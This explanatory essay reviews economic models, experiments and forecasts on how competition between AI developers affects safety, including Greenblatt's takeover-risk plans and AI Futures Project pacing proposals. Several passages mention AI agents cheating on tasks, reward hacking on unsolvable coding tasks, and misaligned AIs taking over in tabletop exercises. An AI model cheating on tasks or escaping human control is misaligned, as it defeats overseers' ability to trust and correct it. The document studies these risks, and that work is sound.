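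Three quantities determine what happens: α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them; and g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The hazard of racing then falls into one of three ranges:

| Hazard of racing | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
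| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is stable and racing is not |

The middle range exists because part of what a firm gains by racing comes at its rival's expense. With a hazard of 0.9 and firms that start level, each earns 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, in units of its initial profit rate. But a firm with a small lead that slows until its rival catches up earns only 0.340 if the rival never slows. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but slowing makes sense for a firm only if it expects its rival to slow too.

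When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms are better off racing than pacing. Neither wants an agreement to slow down, even though racing forever makes a disaster certain eventually, so only an outside rule would slow them. In the same model, a partial improvement in safety could increase the risk. If it reduced the hazard from 1.1 to 0.4, firms that had been pacing at no risk would start to race. Faster progress in safety research, by contrast, favours pacing.

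Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) count more than lost profits when they model two states racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. In their model, a disaster can be far worse than losing the race, even when the winner takes everything, whereas for the bitterest rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model it is no worse than losing. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys.

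In the model, the danger of a catastrophe restrains both states only if both consider it worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. If it would be less bad, both prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. If it would be less bad still, both race, especially when they are close to level. The leading state may also pause out of caution while the lagging state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

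Danger can also make companies wait for each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that can deploy an AI system now or test it first. If the system is fairly likely to be safe, the advantage of moving first can make both deploy too early. If it is more dangerous, each may wait to learn from the other's launch, even if they would earn more in total by both launching early. If it is more dangerous still, neither launches early, with or without competition. But the model assumes that companies can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, which they could not do with AI that had already escaped human control.

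Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan mainly about what one developer's restraint achieves. In Tan's model, a player can only decide who triggers the danger, so the size of the danger doesn't affect its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that holds back can lead its rival to hold back too, so a larger danger gives the firm a stronger reason to hold back.

### What rivals know about each other

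Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. They compare teams that know nothing with teams that know only their own capability and with teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
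| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety to compensate if that capability is low. When all teams' capabilities are public, the risk depends on how far the best team is ahead of the next. At maximum enmity, the second team will give up almost all of its safety to win, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. For two teams with μ = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so the average risk is 67 per cent.

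The table also shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, but is riskier when enmity is high and skill counts for more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public.

These results assume that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) also lets luck affect who wins. Public information then has two opposite effects: rivals who discover that they are close cut corners, while rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The first effect is stronger when small leads decide the race, which makes public information more dangerous than private information. As luck becomes more important, the second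 effect outweighs the first and public information is often safer.

Emery and colleagues also let the losers' AI systems contribute to the danger. The race becomes riskier as those systems contribute more, partly because developers who are behind take fewer precautions. Participants who fell behind also took fewer precautions in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Each developer also has less reason to pay for precautions when the outcome depends on other developers' precautions too.

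Knowing whether a rival has slowed down is different from knowing how good it is. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, considers firms that develop models internally and reveal them only at deployment, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are as before, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before a rival notices is at most about 0.6 units of time. Racing unnoticed for that long would give a firm a lead worth about 36 per cent in extra profit. The model's unit of time is not tied to months or years, so the result cannot be converted into a deadline for real companies. But when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

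This is one reason for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, since an outsider who can see unreleased models shortens the delay. But an evaluator who published detailed capability scores might reveal that two companies were nearly level, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most dangerous situation. An evaluator who only confirmed that a company was keeping to a limit would reveal less.

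Faster detection does not always help either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is moderate, both might stop immediately, but faster detection can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. Transparency therefore works best when companies already have some reason to believe that their rivals want to stop.

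### Are fewer developers always safer?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fragmentation makes AGI more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree. In their 2013 model, the exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

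A larger disagreement comes from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by one of the economists who produced the fragmentation result. In its model, each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold. Risk is highest with two developers. Each additional rival makes them more careful, because a slight loosening is less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals.

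Suppose winning is worth half as much to each player as avoiding a catastrophe, and a player's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology. In the safest equilibrium, two players keep loosening restrictions until loosening them by a further 1 per cent would cut the chance of survival by 0.10 per cent. Five players stop sooner, when the same step would cut that chance by 0.07 per cent.

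By the same formula, two players are the worst case only if winning matters less to them than avoiding a catastrophe. If winning matters ten times as much, two players loosen restrictions until loosening them by another 1 per cent would cut the chance of survival by 0.42 per cent. Five players loosen them further, until the same step would cut it by 0.53 per cent. A company that could tolerate a rival's victory fits Polborn's case better than a government that thinks a rival's victory would end its independence.

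Who joins the race can matter more than how many do. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player sets the level of restriction for everyone, because a more careful player would fall behind without making anyone safer. If two moderate players are joined by a third whose desire to win is twice as strong, the figure of 0.10 per cent rises to 0.17. A third moderate player would have lowered it slightly. For the same reason, there is always another possible equilibrium in which everyone is completely reckless.

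The two models also differ on where a new developer's resources come from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool of resources, so each firm has less to spend when another enters. In Polborn's model, a new player takes no resources from the others, and the only downside of restrictions for a player is a weaker position in the contest. A merger that pools two companies' staff and computing power is closer to the fixed-pool model, and it could make AGI safer by leaving more for safety. A rule that shuts out small developers without passing their resources to the remaining ones is closer to Polborn's model, and it could leave two large developers competing more recklessly than before.

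## What evidence shows that competition lowers safety?

Researchers have tested some of these theories on people playing a laboratory game and on scientists racing to publish. The evidence about AI companies comes mainly from news reports and the companies' own published policies.

### An AI race played for small stakes

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. They then saw each other's choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after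 the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

In each round, both players earned 1 unit of an experimental currency if they both chose Safe and 2 units each if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won the main reward of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it equally. Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

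The researchers' formulas give these expected earnings, in units, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe earns more than always choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, a player limited to these two strategies earns most by matching the rival, and both players earn far more if both stay Safe. But players can also mix their choices, which creates a stronger temptation to choose Unsafe. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the race by half a step. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that choice carries about a 7 per cent chance of a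 setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to 103.

From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The rate was 64 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and 56 per cent in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The higher rate in the 10 per cent group is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

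The rival's last move predicted players' choices better. If a player who had just chosen Safe would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, the estimates imply that seeing the rival choose Unsafe raises that chance to about 65 per cent.

The effect of falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Take a player who would choose Unsafe half of the time when level with the rival. If both players chose Safe in the previous round, the estimates imply that this player would choose Unsafe 57 per cent of the time when one step behind and 43 per cent when one step ahead. If both chose Unsafe, the pattern reverses, to 45 per cent when behind and 55 per cent when ahead. One likely reason for the reversal is that choosing Unsafe puts a player in front, so the leaders include many of the people most inclined to choose it.

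The evidence for the effect after two Safe choices is also weak. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis accounts for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. In the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effects of race position and the rival's last move both fall just short of significance. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns while exploring the data, and they caution against treating them as causal.

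Unlike these players, a company has far more than £2 at stake, must consider regulators and its reputation, and doesn't know the probability of disaster. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and losing the race is safe. An AI catastrophe could also harm the losers, and in Tan's model that removes a reason for restraint.

The experiment also can't show how much of the 58 per cent is due to racing, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe development earns more in each round even apart from the final prize, so some people would presumably choose it without a rival.

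### Scientists racing to publish

Research on scientists comes closer to measuring the effect of competition itself. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective measures of each structure's quality. They used facts available before each project began to predict how often it would be cited, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

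Teams had about a 10 per cent probability of racing for an important protein, compared with 6 per cent for a less important one. They finished the important structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much quality varies between structures). But the quality might be lower because important proteins are harder to work on.

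To separate the effects of difficulty and racing, Hill and Stein compared ordinary teams with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded consortia that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only 19 per cent of their structures have an accompanying publication, compared with 83 per cent for other teams. The two groups did work of similar quality on the least important proteins, but as proteins became more important, quality fell much more steeply among the ordinary teams. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it should have fallen equally in both groups. Hill and Stein attribute the extra fall to competition. They estimate that competition led ordinary teams to finish important structures more than four months (about 20 per cent) sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

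On these figures, competition accounts for about 60 per cent of the quality gap between important and unimportant proteins. Hill and Stein consider their estimate conservative because the consortia may also feel some competitive pressure. The 60 per cent resembles an attributable share, but it is a share of a gap in research quality rather than of the probability of a disaster.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 309 structural biologists, about a tenth of those they contacted. They asked some to imagine a project that very probably had a rival, and others to imagine one that almost certainly did not. With a likely rival, respondents expected to finish in 11 months rather than 17. Their plans scored only 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers produced similar results in most other fields. People may be reluctant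 to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect on precautions could be larger.

Hill and Stein suggest that the result should apply elsewhere if competitors agree on which projects are valuable, they lose a lot by finishing second, and more time improves quality. AI companies largely agree on which capabilities are valuable, and a company that falls behind can lose customers and investors. It is less certain how much safer AI would be if companies had more time, and Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree on a closely related point.

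The size of the effect does not carry over to settings with a different baseline failure rate, because the same loss of quality can multiply failures by very different amounts. Suppose that the quality of safety work follows a bell curve, that a system fails if quality is below some threshold, and that competition lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations. If 35 per cent of systems would fail without competition, 51 per cent fail with it, which is about 1.4 times as many. If only 1 in 1,000 would fail without competition, 3.6 in 1,000 fail with it, which is 3.6 times as many.

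Mistakes are also easier to repair in biology than in AI, where developers might have no chance to try again if a flawed system caused a catastrophe. Hill and Stein find that later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, and they estimate that such improvements have cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

### What AI companies have put in writing

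The Decoder, a news site, noted reports from the spring of 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. One would expect this from a company in a hurry. But OpenAI was also adopting automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, so the shorter reviews may not have covered less.

Changes to testing schedules can be hard to interpret. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly, but an outsider might have seen the change as cutting corners.

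Safety frameworks, in which companies set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will use, are more informative. Some describe how the company would respond to a less careful rival. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

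If OpenAI kept to these conditions, the clause might add little danger. But OpenAI would judge the risk it added against a world that a rival had already made more dangerous. Several companies could each conclude that their own adjustment added little risk, even if the adjustments together added a lot.

Anthropic has changed its commitments more explicitly because of competition. In its original policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause. An executive told TIME,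 as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The current policy is Version 3.4, which was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The company now distinguishes the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

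- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and clearly no rival will soon match it, the company will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay as needed to do so.
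- If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of the listed cases covers a close rival with weak safeguards, although the pressure to compromise on safety would be greatest then. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the list, but does not promise to.

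These documents are good evidence that competition affects what companies will promise. They are weaker evidence about what companies do, and a company that wants to drop an expensive promise has a reason to blame its rivals. Anthropic attributes part of the change to something other than competition, saying that specific lists of required safeguards had proved too rigid. Its commitments can also raise standards, since it promises to be more careful if its rivals are. Easing the pressure on one company could therefore make another safer.

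### Companies that held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, although it had planned to release the model in October. The decision contradicts the simplest version of the theory that competition lowers safety, in which a company releases whatever it has because its rivals would.

But a model that does badly in alignment tests may also be a poor product, so OpenAI could have had a commercial reason to withhold it. The gap in its releases was also short, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Competitive pressure may have been unusually weak at the time, too. OpenAI's leaders had recently agreed that the pace of development was a problem, and the company signed the White House Accord the day after news of the decision broke.

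In November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In February, the company had set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose both the goal and the test of success, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that racing always crowds out safety work.

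Large differences between rivals' models could also seem to count against the theory. For example, in a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, one developer's model might cheat in 1 per cent of runs, while a competitor's two models cheat in 8 and 64 per cent.

Both developers would be in the same race, so racing alone couldn't explain why the highest cheating rate was 64 times the lowest. It also couldn't easily explain why one of the competitor's models cheated eight times as often as the other. These differences would suggest that a developer can do a lot to reduce cheating while the race continues.

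However, it wouldn't show that racing has little effect. If racing doubled every model's cheating rate, the rates without racing would range from 0.5 to 32 per cent, and the highest would still be 64 times the lowest. The test results would be the same whether racing caused half of the cheating or none of it.

### The missing comparison group

Hill and Stein could estimate the effect of competition because some scientists did similar work with less need to be first. Frontier AI has no such comparison group, because every company that builds the most capable models has close rivals. Universities and small developers may feel less pressure, but they don't build systems with the same dangers.

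Other comparisons run into similar problems. Comparing a company before and after competition intensified would mix the effect of racing with the effects of changes in its models, staff and knowledge of the risks. Leaders and followers are hard to compare because whatever put a company ahead, such as better researchers, may also improve its safety work. The cautious, publicly funded developer that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues favour could serve as a comparison group for AI, much like the structural-genomics group. Researchers would still have to allow for any differences between it and other developers in staff, computing power and aims.

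Outsiders also can't see most safety spending. Anthropic requires itself to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering its evaluations, its safeguards and the risk that remains. But it doesn't require the report to include budgets or staff numbers.

Even with better data on spending, the share of risk attributable to racing would remain uncertain. Suppose researchers established that racing cuts safety work by 40 per cent, and that the baseline risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If risk is inversely proportional to the amount of safety work, removing racing lowers it to 12 per cent, so the attributable share is 40 per cent. If risk is inversely proportional to the square of the amount of safety work, it falls to 7.2 per cent and the share is 64 per cent. If the extra work would not solve the problems that matter, the risk stays at 20 per cent and the share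 is zero. No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so researchers cannot use past cases to work out which relation is right, and have to rely on judgement to estimate the whole effect.

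## What do forecasters expect a slowdown to do to the risk?

There is no comparison group, so some forecasters estimate the risk in several imagined futures, including some where governments or companies hold development back and others where almost nobody does. The differences between these estimates are the closest we have to a direct answer on how a slowdown would change the risk, but the futures differ in more than the amount of racing.

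### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five futures in order of political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up for the sake of safety. For each one he estimates the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems take control away from people. Charbel Raphael, a critic of the framework, sets out the figures like this, with the probability of each future and its contribution to the total risk:

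| Plan | Political will and time for safety work | Probability of the plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation; about 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | The US government secures a lead; 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead; 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
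| E | Almost no effort | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | | 100% | | 38.15% |

Plans D and E contribute more than four fifths of the total. Suppose a campaign moves 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C, by persuading the leading company to spend its lead on safety. The total then falls by:

10% × (45% − 20%) = 2.5 percentage points

That leaves a risk of 35.65 per cent. A shift of the same size from Plan E to Plan D would lower the total risk by 3 points, but one from Plan B to Plan A would lower it by only 0.6. This helps explain why Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, even though Plan A is by far the safest. These calculations don't account for how hard each shift would be. Ten extra points would triple the probability of Plan A, from 5 to 15 per cent, but would raise that of Plan C by only two fifths.

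Better safety techniques could lower the total risk almost as much without any change in political will. If they cut the risk under Plan D from 45 to 40 per cent, the total would fall by 2.25 percentage points.

Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on AI forecasting, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But skill at predicting next year's AI systems may not carry over to predicting whether humanity can control far more capable ones.

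### From 75 per cent to 40

The AI Futures Project's figures of 75 and 40 per cent come from a list of proposals published in August 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four ways in which the US government could pace domestic companies:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing power for other uses, such as 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish;
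- a rule that only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research;
- a cap on the risk that each company may run.

The two percentages illustrate the cap. The outside assessors would have the same access as employees. Each company would try to persuade them with a safety case, an argument that its systems will neither cause serious harm nor escape human control. A company whose estimated risk was over the cap would have to change its plans.

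In the example, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The cap reduces this to around 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this averages roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three frontier companies. They acknowledge that this limit is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

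A slower takeoff needs a stricter monthly limit on risk, because companies run that risk for longer. Three companies that each run a 1 per cent risk every month reach a combined risk of 40 per cent after about 17 months, which is close to the length of takeoff at full speed. If the rules stretched takeoff to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent, each company's average risk would have to fall to about 0.6 per cent a month.

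Lifland and colleagues give these numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The 35-point gap shows how large a benefit they find plausible, but it is not a settled forecast.

Their group has also become doubtful about using the cap now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies might then continue dangerous development with official approval. Westover also warns that a rule which blocks only dangerous deployments may take effect too late.

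The 40 per cent figure therefore applies to a system that works. If the system has a one-in-three chance of working and otherwise changes nothing, the expected fall in risk is about 12 percentage points rather than 35. If a failed system would add 5 points of risk by giving false approval, the expected fall is about 8 points.

Greenblatt's figures imply a similar proportional benefit from a much lower starting risk. Moving from his Plan D to his Plan C cuts the risk from 45 to 20 per cent, which lowers the cumulative hazard by about 63 per cent, the same proportion as going from 75 to 40 per cent. This agreement is only weak support for either estimate, because Greenblatt works with the AI Futures Project.

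### The odds for AI 2040

He and five others wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Its recommended course is also called Plan A, but the other letters don't match his earlier list. In *AI 2040*, Plan D is a race at full speed, Plan C uses some of the US lead for safety, and Plan B does the same while sabotaging Chinese AI. Plan S shuts down frontier development.

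Under the scenario's Plan A, the United States and China agree not to let AI rapidly improve itself. They publish their AI research, which helps outsiders find dangers and lets other companies and countries catch up. They also build new data centres in a way that lets a rival destroy them if the deal collapses. Otherwise, a renewed race would start with far more computing power than the old one and go even faster.

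In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group behind Plan A, recalls the group's range for the chance that the plan, or something like it, will be adopted as roughly 5 to 20 per cent. Even with Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at something like 15 per cent, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. A summary by the company Timewell reports a lower range for adoption, 3 to 15 per cent, and gives 25 to 50 per cent for a race at full speed.

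If Plan A cut the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, each percentage point added to its chance of adoption would lower the overall risk by 0.6 points. This is a rough estimate, because the 75 per cent refers to AI takeover and the 15 per cent to any total catastrophe. The benefit also depends on what Plan A replaces. If it replaced a future with a 20 per cent risk, each added point would lower the overall risk by only 0.05 points.

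Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe to be safe. He thinks this is most likely early on, before they have much experience. His next biggest worry is that the deal breaks down, for example during a war over Taiwan. Only the second failure involves a return to racing, so on his account a good part of the remaining risk has other causes.

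The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But the exercises are weak evidence of how much a deal would help, because the person playing the AIs often decides whether they are aligned. They are more useful for showing how a plan might fail. In one game, the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

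### How long would particular rules delay AI?

The AI Futures Project also uses a model of AI progress to estimate how much particular rules would delay it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) examines the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants in law, along with Anthropic's two voluntary delays. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may use to make its models more capable.

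| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| No use of a new model in AI research for 60–90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| The same rule for 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, the long first stage of training | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself |

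The estimates for the first three measures are medians, and Lifland stresses that those for the waiting period come from wide distributions. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, but postponing one run for six weeks still achieves little because research continues in the meantime. A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects can build up. Lifland generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule that started later or covered only major releases would presumably delay AI less.

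The cap would be a much bigger change. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, so a 15 per cent limit would cut that share by about three quarters. Much of the rest would go to serving customers and to safety research. Independent auditors would check the company's records of how it used its chips.

### Why a delay is not yet a reduction in risk

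A delay lowers the risk only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Kokotajlo gives the example of the coding tasks that companies use to train their models. Some are impossible to solve honestly, so a model earns a reward only by cheating. Companies try to find and remove these tasks, but he thinks competition makes this a lower priority than it should be. With more time, they could clean the data, restart training runs that had gone wrong, and keep using designs that reason in readable text, even if unreadable ones were several times as efficient.

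A developer could also have extra time and do none of this. In one of the tabletop exercises, the players sharply restricted computing power for AI development but could not see how companies used what was left. Few researchers could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that something like this happened in about two games.

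Lifland and colleagues also think that an extra month late in takeoff is worth more than one early on, because the danger is greater then and researchers have more capable AIs to help them. A fixed limit on research computing adds most of its time early. The nine-month rule allows faster progress at first but slows the later stages more, and it has its largest effect if takeoff is fast. Two rules that delay superintelligence by the same number of months could therefore reduce the risk by very different amounts.

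Delay can also have drawbacks. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI development and then resume in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which can adjust to how well institutions are coping, but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that a year would be enough. Larsen and Dean call the year gained by their cap "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. Taken literally, this puts the risk above 50 per cent even with the delay, compared with 40 per cent in the August example they both helped write. But the two figures refer to different rules, and a risk cap that worked could make companies fix particular dangers as well as slow down. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk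 very small, which is partly why he disagrees with Amodei.

### Would China use the time to catch up?

Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely, which weakens the common objection that a US slowdown would let China win. They put the US lead at about four to eight months, but Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so a US pause would slow them too. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

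They add that racing might not protect the lead. US companies can't yet keep out foreign state hackers, so China could steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it. Slower progress and a rush to improve security might leave the United States further ahead when it matters. China might also choose to slow down, since it has its own reasons to want safe AI.

These replies support a short slowdown better than a long one. The United States could gain about a year at most by acting alone, and that estimate depends on how much China relies on American research. Kokotajlo used to favour starting with a deal, but now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. He expects China to take negotiations more seriously once the United States has made real sacrifices.

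The same problem affects Greenblatt's Plan B, in which the US government secures one to three years for safety work. Charbel Raphael objected that competition from China could make that lead illusory. Greenblatt replied that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI companies. That might gain time, but it could also raise the risk of war, which an estimate of AI takeover risk doesn't include.

Charbel Raphael then asked Anthropic's model Claude to revise the 13 per cent risk for Plan B, and it gave about 27 per cent. A language model's guess is little evidence of the true risk, but it can be used to test how much the total depends on this estimate. Since Plan B has a probability of 10 per cent, doubling its risk would raise the total by only 1.4 percentage points. The total would rise further if the same problem affected Plans C and D.

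### Critics of AI 2040

Some critics think *AI 2040* asks for too little. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argues that researchers may find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The commenter wants governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the United States once did with radar, whereas Plan A would publish that research.

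Defenders of the plan reply that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the danger. Another participant points out that if only Washington and Beijing had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. The two sides also disagree about where safety progress will come from. The critic trusts the large AI companies less than a few theorists who need little computing power, and so thinks little would be lost by keeping the companies' discoveries secret.

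Others in the discussion want a longer halt. One would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to shutting development down, but fears that a new president might abandon the agreement before researchers had made enough progress on alignment. He says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that a deal could last for decades.

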